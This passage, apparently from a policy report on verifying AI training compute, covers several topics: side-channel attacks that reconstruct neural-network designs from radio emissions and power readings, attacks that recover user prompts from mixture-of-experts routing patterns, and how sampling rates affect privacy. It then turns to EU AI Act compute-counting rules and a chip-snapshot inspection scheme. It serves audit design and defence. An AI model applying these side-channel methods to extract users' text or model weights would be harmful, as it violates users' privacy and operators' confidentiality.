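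In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a 2026 security conference paper, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered the designs of neural networks without going near the cable. Parts of a GPU constantly emit weak radio waves, and the network's use of memory changes their strength, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Using a receiver that fits in a backpack, the researchers picked up these changes from up to six meters away and also tested reception through a wall. They recorded eight million readings a second but reduced them to 10,000 a second before reconstructing the network.

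They tested their system on 260 networks it had not seen before, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The system correctly identified the layer type for 97.6% of time steps and 94.0% of the layers' settings. Its complete layer sequences were less accurate. Correcting one took an average of about one edit for every seven layers, and about one for every five in variants of a 101-layer image network.

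Xiao and colleagues used five consumer GPUs, and Maia and colleagues used consumer and workstation cards. Neither team tested a large language model spread over many data-center chips, where readings from each chip would cover only that chip's part of the work. However, an auditor would have the operator's permission, which these attackers lacked, and could leave a sensor in place for months. The sensor could be a coil like the one Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around an H200's power cables, in much the same position as the $3 sensor.

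### Recovering text from mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. Which experts run depends on the token and its context, so the pattern of work depends on what the user wrote.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used that pattern to infer what users had written. Their attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model, as another customer of the same cloud might. The program monitors hardware it shares with the model, such as caches, or reads the GPU's performance counters. The main test model, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and sends each token to six experts per layer.

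The model reads a prompt in bulk, so the attacker sees only how many tokens went to each expert, but those counts can still reveal the prompt's subject. Ding and colleagues found that 353 of the model's 1,664 experts had clearly different loads for prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, 85 did. The model generates its answer one token at a time, so the attacker can see which experts each token used and work out the words.

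Ding and colleagues report 99.8% success in inferring patients' private inputs and 92.8% in reconstructing responses. The health records were synthetic, and the largest model had about 16 billion parameters and fitted on one GPU. The attack also follows a single prompt, whereas a busy chatbot would mix tokens from many users in each batch, which should make the counts harder to interpret.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much text an attacker could recover from a perfect record of the router's choices. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded which experts it chose, and trained a decoder to turn the choices back into text. On new passages of 32 tokens, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that ignored neighboring tokens recovered 63.1%.

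A short calculation shows why the record contains so much. The model chooses four of 32 experts in each layer, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15.1 bits of information. Over 24 layers, the most the choices could contain is

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token.

Some combinations are more common than others, which lowers the limit to 206 bits by Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements. The true figure is lower still because the layers' choices overlap. But identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes at most log₂(201,088), or about 17.6 bits, so the record could be highly repetitive and still identify the token. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but the decoder still recovered some of the text.

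They took the records from the model's software, so the 91.2% does not measure what a probe or a hardware counter could achieve. They also did not measure accuracy with records from only some of the layers, or test a decoder on a different model.

They advise protecting routing records as carefully as the text. An operator might keep these records to balance the load between experts, and an auditor could easily mistake them for harmless performance data. Ordinary chip readings can also be more sensitive in these models. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that when the experts sit on different chips, a record of which chip was active at each moment can reveal the router's choices.

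### Which sampling rates are safe

Classifying a workload needs less detail than reconstructing a model, so a slower sampling rate could protect privacy without making the audit useless. These are the rates at which each method has worked:

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | What it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 1 | Training or other work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a building | 2 or more | A large training run |
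| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions | 10,000 | Network design |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in power cables | 38,000 or more | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field of a power cable | 47,000 | Network design |

The attacks on mixture-of-experts models do not have a comparable rate, because they need information about each prompt or each token.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well on recordings with fewer readings per second. But even the sparsest recordings kept about 38,000 readings a second, almost four times the rate Xiao and colleagues used to reconstruct networks, so they may not protect a model's design.

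A much slower probe might still separate training from inference. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the stages of training differ most clearly in fluctuations below 200 cycles a second, and capturing those takes roughly 400 readings a second. They did not test a rate that low, but their published recordings come from 17 named language models, so other researchers could use them to check whether a slower signal is enough and whether it also reveals which model is running.

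None of these leakage experiments tested one reading a second, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that Rahman and Tajdari's readings protect privacy. Such slow readings probably hide most of a network's design and its users' text, because if a chatbot generates a token every 10 milliseconds, a one-second average covers 100 passes through every layer, with tokens from every user in the batch. The risk would be greater on a private system with one user and the model's experts on separate chips, because the averages would then describe only that person's requests.

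The safe sampling rate may also fall as methods improve. Maia and colleagues thought sampling below 47,000 readings a second would make short steps hard to capture. Xiao and colleagues later reconstructed networks from 10,000 readings a second, although they had produced those readings by smoothing a much faster recording.

An average over each second is also safer than a single instantaneous reading, because averaging removes the fine detail before anyone stores it. A model repeats the same layers for every token, so instantaneous readings could land on different points of the cycle and gradually build up a picture of the whole. Some oscilloscopes use this principle to display signals that are too fast for them to sample directly.

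### What slow readings still reveal

Even one reading a second can reveal facts about a model. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 40 GB, so the memory reading roughly indicates the model's size unless the serving software has reserved the rest of the chip's memory. The MIT classifier that recognized network designs used similar readings, taken at a different rate. It chose from a list of known designs, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

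The building's power meter can expose a training setting when someone combines it with other records. Suppose an auditor knows that the invented developer is training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 1,000 chips at 40% utilization. The chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and training takes 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the run processes about 3.3 million tokens a second. If the meter shows a cycle of 1.2 seconds, and each cycle ends in one weight update, then

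3.3 million × 1.2 ≈ 4 million tokens per update.

That number is the batch size, which developers choose carefully and may keep secret. The auditor now has it, although the meter did not read it from the code. Slow readings contain commercial information, though probably not prompts, so "content-agnostic", the other term Rahman and Tajdari use, is a better description than "privacy-preserving".

### Limiting what an audit collects

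An audit standard could set a maximum sampling rate as well as a minimum. Without a maximum, readings are likely to become more detailed, because more detail can improve detection. Rahman and Tajdari recommend testing other sampling rates and suggest adding more detailed counters. The performance counters that WAVE uses to identify inference workloads are similar in kind to those that Ding and colleagues used to infer illnesses. A sensible rule would allow a faster rate or a new counter only after someone had tested what information it leaked.

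The most dependable way to limit an external probe would be to place an electronic filter between the sensor and the recorder to block fast fluctuations. The developer could inspect the filter before installation and seal it in place. A software limit would be easier to change without anyone noticing.

Slower sampling makes disguised training harder to catch. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case was a small fine-tuning job hidden in a stream of inference. Their classifier caught 43% of it when the classifier's training data did not include that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a similar disguise with their fast probe and caught at least 98% of it after adding a rule aimed at the weight update. The two tests used different workloads, so the gap only roughly indicates how much faster sampling helps. An auditor could use slow readings routinely and add a faster probe when other evidence raised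 suspicion.

The monitor could also process its readings on site and send out only the result. Sending Rahman and Tajdari's summary figures for each 30-second window would hide little, because they include average memory use. If the monitor sent only the label, nearly everything else would stay hidden. A label for every window would still show when training started, paused and stopped, so one label per job is better where the auditor does not need the timing.

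Some readings could be discarded earlier. The classifier version Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. The second stage uses only patterns over time, not absolute levels of memory and power. If the auditor already knows that a job is AI work, the monitor could delete those levels immediately. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier goes further, reducing about 49 million readings from a five-second recording to 30 figures, none of which depends on the signal's absolute strength.

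An auditor who has only a label, however, cannot check a disputed result. Some false alarms are certain, and a developer accused of hiding a training run would want the original readings examined. The monitor could keep the readings in encrypted storage on site for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and release only the part that covers a disputed job. Either both sides or an independent arbiter would have to approve the release.

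Early deletion also prevents an auditor from rechecking old readings with a better classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier missed one disguise completely, but a retrained version caught every example of it. The auditor can retrain a classifier without keeping customers' readings by recording its own test workloads, as both research teams did.

Developers could protect themselves by adding noise. Maia and colleagues found that unrelated work on the same GPU hid the network's design once that work used about half of the chip's capacity. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest running dummy calculations to conceal which experts are active. But dummy work also makes the workload harder to classify, and an auditor could reasonably suspect the developer of hiding a training run. Limits on the monitor avoid this problem because they leave the workload unchanged.

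## Models: how training compute is counted under the EU AI Act and other rules

Hardware readings can show that chips were training a model, but someone still has to decide how much of the compute belongs to that model. The European Union needs a rule for this because its AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took a lot of compute to train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on what to count and how to estimate it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. (The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its "provider". Here that company is the developer, and the provider is the company that operates the chips.)

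### The two EU thresholds

The lower threshold helps to identify general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

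The draft guidelines set this threshold at 10²² FLOP, with no condition on the type of output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the threshold after concluding that some of its example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of those the Act should cover.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced models in capability and therefore poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

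The invented developer from the first section, with 1,000 chips running at 40% of their peak rate, would pass 10²³ FLOP in about three days and reach 10²⁵ in nine and a half months.

The two thresholds use different definitions of training compute. For the lower one, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. For the higher one, the developer counts "cumulative" compute, which also includes work such as generating training data. One model can therefore have two correct totals, so an audit record has to specify which total it contains.

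A developer must estimate the cumulative training compute before starting its main pre-training run, because it has to allocate the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, since later training could raise the total above the threshold.

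The higher threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had made no commitment. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's online version of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

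The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's publication page dates them to 18 July 2025 and listed no revision in May 2026. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives the same date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but these are probably mistakes, because the 10²³ threshold it describes is the one from 2025.

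### What counts towards the cumulative total

The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then gives examples on both sides:

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights went into this one | Yes |
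| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learned from by distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
| Experiments that contributed only lessons for the researchers | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text, images or other material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

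For the invented developer, the main run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the fine-tuning of 2.9 × 10²² FLOP both count, for a total of about 6.0 × 10²³. The 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP used for other experiments does not count if those experiments produced only knowledge. Serving the model to end users does not count either, unless the developer used the model's answers as training data.

The same rules would put the compute figure for Moshi, the French speech model, near the low end of its possible range. They would exclude debugging and failed runs but count the training of Helium, because Moshi inherited Helium's weights.

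Excluding evaluations avoids penalizing developers for testing their models. The exclusion for experiments is harder to audit because it depends on how the results are used later. A job that generates synthetic data is exempt if the experiment fails and the developer discards the results, but it counts if the data goes into training. The developer may not decide until months after the job ends, and the scheduler's log won't show the decision. An auditor therefore needs a record that links each dataset and set of weights to the jobs that produced it.

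The annex does not mention training steps that a developer loses when a job fails between checkpoints. The developer never used the weights those steps produced, so the steps arguably contributed nothing to the model. An estimate based on chip-hours would normally include them.

### Estimating from hardware or from the model's design

The Commission accepts both methods described in the first section. If the number of chips changes during training, a developer using the hardware-based method calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

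Developers must count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, but a chip's peak rate depends on the precision. For Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak rate but slower connections, Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit training and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit training. An auditor who assumed that an 8-bit run used 16-bit numbers would start with a peak rate about a third too low.

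The other method works from the model's design. For a large language model in which every parameter processes every token, the annex gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the full parameter count would give too high a figure. A model with 200 billion parameters that uses 20 billion for each token would appear to need ten times its real compute. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the EU rules, discusses the difficulty of making estimates for complex designs and the need for standard methods.

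The formula also leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. A footnote in the annex allows this if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. That condition appears to be a mistake. Let *w* be the model's width, which is the number of values that represent a token inside each layer, and let *n* be the length of the context. A standard layer has about 12*w*² parameters, so passing a token through it takes about 24*w*² operations. Relating the token to its context adds about 2*nw*. The added share is

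2*nw* ÷ 24*w*² = *n* ÷ 12*w*.

The model's width therefore has to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length, but the footnote applies this test to the number of parameters. With a context of 128,000 tokens, a model would pass the footnote's test if it had far more than about 10,700 parameters, as every modern language model does. Yet if its width were 8,000, the arithmetic the formula omits would be a third larger than the arithmetic it counts. At the same width with a context of 8,000 tokens, the omitted arithmetic would add only about 8%, so the error matters mainly for training on long documents.

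The hardware method has a similar problem. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The annex excludes the extra two, so a total from on-chip counters could be a third too high.

The Commission asks for estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, with the assumptions written down. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. An auditor should look most closely at the assumptions behind estimates between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, because an acceptable error in that range could hide a model that is over the threshold.

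### Recalculating an example from the annex

The Commission based the 10²³ threshold on eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters. One of them, "Model H", is a language model whose training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The annex gives its compute as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The time comes to 1.332 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so at a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ the most the chips could have done is

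1.332 × 10⁹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The annex assumes 50% utilization, which gives 6.6 × 10²³. The printed figure, 6.5 × 10²³, corresponds to 49%. Both are at the top of Epoch AI's usual range for large training runs, 30 to 50%. At 40% the total would be 5.3 × 10²³. At 30% it would be 4.0 × 10²³, which is outside the permitted margin around the printed figure.

The formula based on the model's design raises more doubt. Model H has one billion parameters, so 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP would mean training it on about 108 trillion tokens. The most used for any other example is 36 trillion. With that much data, Model H's compute would be about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and its utilization only 16%. Either the model was trained on an exceptional amount of data, the chips ran far below 50% utilization, or some of the hours went to other work, such as running a larger model for it to learn from.

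Model H's classification doesn't depend on the answer, because its total would exceed 10²³ at any utilization above about 8%. But the example shows that a hardware estimate can be wrong by a factor of three even when it assumes a plausible utilization. Asking for both estimates is an easy check, although the parameter and token counts reveal more than the total does.

The examples also show that a model's training compute is only loosely related to its size. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens is above it at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

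### When another company modifies a model

The Commission treats a model as beginning with its main pre-training run. Any later training by the same developer, even after release, counts toward that model's total compute. If a different company modifies the model, it normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, those duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

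The invented developer's model has a total of 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, so another company could use up to a third of that, 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, to modify it without taking on these duties. If that company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A company that used 10²³ FLOP would then take on the duties only because the original developer kept its total secret. For models with systemic risk, the fallback limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

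Under the one-third rule and the rule on inherited weights, a model can exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the weights, and a second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31% of the original compute. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the first company's own model is below the threshold, and the second company's work is below a third of the original compute, so by these criteria neither would have to notify the Commission. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to. In a particular case, the Commission could designate the model or depart from the one-third rule, which is only indicative. It would first need to know who had trained the weights and how much compute each company had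 used.

### Counting a distilled model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose training a teacher with 300 billion active parameters on 11 trillion tokens took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on the better half.

Training the student takes 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion, or 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing the text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token, so each half of the text takes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total depends on where the count stops:

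| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Also writing the text it trained on | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Also writing the discarded text | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Also training the teacher | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

The last figure is 44 times the first. The Commission's annex counts compute only through the third row. It includes generating the synthetic text, because that text was private, but exempts the teacher's own training. The student's total therefore stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, although it learned everything from a model above that threshold.

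If the developer published the synthetic text, the count would fall to the figure in the first row. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for a company that downloads the text, but the exemption as written also covers the company that generated it, which knows where it came from.

The total would also change if the developer had made the student by cutting down the teacher's network and training what remained. The student would then contain some of the teacher's weights, so the teacher's compute would count and put the student over the threshold. The scheduler's log could look much the same in both cases, so the auditor would need to know which weights the student started from.

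The outcome is less clear when the same company makes both models. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. A student that counts as a later stage of the teacher is already part of a model with systemic risk. If the student counts as a new model, its total is 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer need not notify anyone, which gives the developer an obvious reason to prefer this reading.

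The case for including the teacher's training is that much of the student's ability comes from it, so the student's own total understates what the student can do. But one teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its compute to each would count the same work many times. The teacher may also belong to another company that keeps its total secret. Recording the teacher's identity next to the student's total would link the two models without combining their compute figures.

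### The definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations. It covers the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better attempts at a task) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

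That definition mentions neither synthetic data nor teacher models. On a narrow reading, the distilled student's total would be 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator could argue that generating the text was part of the training. The EU's annex leaves less room for dispute because it explicitly mentions generating synthetic data.

New York's legislature treated distillation differently in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended text sets developers' current duties.

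The 2025 wording passed the teacher's legal status to the student without adding their totals together, but it would still have needed a rule on synthetic data. At 40% utilization and $5 per chip-hour, training the hypothetical student would cost about $2 million, and generating its text would cost about another $21 million. If the teacher had been large enough for the bill to apply, the student's status would have depended on whether the cost of generating the text counted.

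### Compute outside the final run

All these rules leave out most of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a quarter of that spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (see the first section). Research computing cost about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 and, over 12-month periods, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai.

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs separately. They divided each model's estimated FLOP by the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They assumed a company pays for most of a model's research several months before release, so they matched each period of spending to models released a quarter later.

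The results depend on a few assumptions. Training one of MiniMax's video models, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, though that is too low because the research spending still includes work on them. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only computing it bought from other companies. If it also did research on its own chips, its true share for final runs is below the estimated 12.3%. Utilization during reinforcement learning is also uncertain, since the article's main text gives 5 to 20% and its appendix gives 1 to 10%.

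A regulator that wanted to include this research would have to divide it among models. Suppose a developer releases two models, A and B, whose final training runs used 6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also spends 24 × 10²⁴ FLOP on experiments. Its records link a quarter of that compute to A and half to B, and the remaining quarter served no particular model.

| Rule | Model A (10²⁴ FLOP) | Model B (10²⁴ FLOP) |
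|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 6 | 2 |
| All experiments divided in proportion to the final runs | 24 | 8 |
| Linked experiments assigned directly, the rest divided in proportion | 16.5 | 15.5 |

With a threshold of 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the first rule covers neither model, the second covers A and the third covers both. The second rule needs no information about individual experiments, but it attributes too little compute to B, a difficult project with a small final run. The third is more accurate if the developer labels its work honestly, but the developer could label work on a model near the threshold as work on one far below it.

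An experiment run in 2025 may improve every model the company releases for years, which also makes its compute hard to attribute. Assigning all of it to each model would count it repeatedly, and assigning it only to the first would understate the compute used to develop the later ones. The EU avoids this problem by not counting such experiments. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to reflect what one model can do, because an abandoned experiment adds nothing to that model's weights.

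The exclusion works less well for measuring how much AI research a company is doing. For that, the developer could report the compute used in all its experiments as one company-wide total. Nobody would have to decide which model had benefited, and the total would reveal less about any single project.

### Who receives the total and what it reveals

In the EU, developers send notifications to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They use a platform called EU SEND, which the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe as protecting the confidentiality of submissions. The Office can also request a model's technical documentation, which covers its design, training process, computing resources and energy consumption. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from keeping this documentation.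 National authorities can have the Office request information on their behalf, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents about its uses, technical requirements and training data. The FAQ does not list training compute among the contents of these documents. A company planning a large modification may therefore lack the figure it needs for the one-third rule, and may have to estimate it or use the fallback limit.

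Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list suggests that its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, the requests concerned safety and security, copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq does not mention training compute, but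 the Commission can demand the documents that would contain it.

A rival can roughly estimate what a model cost from its total training FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions for pre-training (15 to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour), the hypothetical developer's main run would have cost between about $0.7 million and $3.3 million. A cloud provider that already knew the run took 400,000 chip-hours could also use the total to calculate utilization, which would show how efficient a competitor was if the provider trained its own models.

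A description of how training compute was calculated can reveal more than the total. A developer that calculates it from hardware may state the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. One that calculates it from the model's design may state the number of parameters and tokens. The total alone reveals neither number, because a larger model trained on fewer tokens could have the same total. A developer that wants to protect its design can send a general description of the method and keep the inputs ready for inspection.

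MiniMax and Z.ai gave up some of this privacy when they published prospectuses to list their shares in Hong Kong. Both prospectuses show how much the company spent on research computing, and MiniMax's also breaks down revenue by product. Outsiders could combine those figures with published details of the models to estimate how each company split its spending between final training runs and other research. They still could not precisely estimate the compute for an individual model whose details were secret, as the tenfold range for Hailuo 02 shows.

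## Training runs: weight snapshots and training transcripts

The EU's counting rules depend on which weights a job started from and which data it used, and a scheduler's log records neither. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get this information and check it without taking the developer's word for it. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the developer's records account for those chips' fingerprints.

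Shavit designed the scheme for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including rival governments checking on each other. An auditor who wants to attribute compute to training runs would need much of the same evidence. The scheme is still a design, with a list of unsolved problems.

### What the chip and the developer record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard, and updates it throughout training. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy the shard to the developer's own storage and calculate a hash of it. The firmware would store the hash in chip memory that only it can change, or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load different weights just before a snapshot.

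Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, but the hash commits the developer to them. If an inspector later asks for the shard that produced a hash, only the original shard will match it.

The shard is only a list of numbers, so the developer keeps a training transcript to explain where it came from. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings (including the training code and random seed) and the checkpoints saved during the run. It passes if repeating the training it describes produces weights that include the logged shard.

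### Linking jobs into one run

The invented developer's main run took three jobs, but the scheduler's log would look the same if each job had trained a separate model. The transcript distinguishes these cases because, in a single run, the second job loads the checkpoint that the first job saved, so the saved and loaded checkpoints have the same hash.

The snapshots link the transcript to the hardware. Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the developer's 1,000 chips would log about 1,670 snapshots during the 17-day run. Shards from chips in the second job should match the middle of the transcript, and those from the third job should match the end.

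A developer could try to pass off the three jobs as three small runs by claiming that each began with fresh weights. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The inspector can run the same generator, and weights that had already been trained would not match its output.

Fine-tuning legitimately starts from trained weights, so a practical rule would have to let a transcript name an earlier transcript as its starting point. Those links would also help with the EU's rules on inherited weights. If a developer made a small model by cutting down a larger one, the small model's transcript would start with the larger model's weights. A distilled model's transcript would start with random weights and list the teacher model's text among its training data. If a second company continued the training, the inspector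 would also need the first company's transcript.

After a crash, the developer may change a setting or skip some data before resuming from the last checkpoint. Snapshots from the lost steps would then not match the final transcript, so the developer would also have to keep a record of those steps.

The developer also needs transcripts for small training runs, because a shard from a minor experiment looks like a shard from an enormous run. Inspectors need a transcript for every run on the chips they choose, and nobody knows in advance which chips those will be, so the developer has to keep transcripts for all its runs. For Moshi, the French speech model, that would have been more than 3,500 transcripts. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

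### How many chips to inspect

The inspector has to find at least one chip that took part in the large run and logged a snapshot of it. Shavit's formula for the number of inspections in each round, *s*, is

*s* = (*m* ÷ *T*) × log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*), where

*q* = (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fm*)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
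| *a* | FLOP one chip can do in a day at its peak rate | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run | 365 days |
| *C* | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *m* | Time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
| *q* | Chance that one inspection finds a snapshot of the run | calculated below |

At its peak rate, a chip like the H100 would need about 115,000 days to do 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a year-long run needs at least

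9.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 314 chips.

These are 0.314% of the owner's chips. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, which gives

*q* = 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298.

One inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That falls to 10% when

*n* = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771.

The inspectors therefore need 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 every 30 days. (The caption of Shavit's table gives the run's length as 30 days, but its figures match a run of a year. A 30-day run would need about 758 inspections a year, so the slip hardly matters.)

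A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more rounds in which to find them. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. The size of the run matters far more. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit gives these figures:

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
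| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 13,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| Hypothetical model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

A run ten times larger needs about a tenth as many inspections, because it uses ten times as many chips or runs on them for ten times as long. The number of inspections rises in proportion to how many chips the owner has.

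The formula assumes that training uses every chip at its peak rate, which is the hardest case for the inspector. At 40% utilization, the run in the example would occupy 785 chips and need about 308 inspections. Another simplification makes the inspector's task look easier than it is, because snapshots from early in a run do not show that it later passed the size limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2*H*. To catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, an inspector would have to set *H* at half that size, which would take about 1,530 inspections of the same 100,000 chips.

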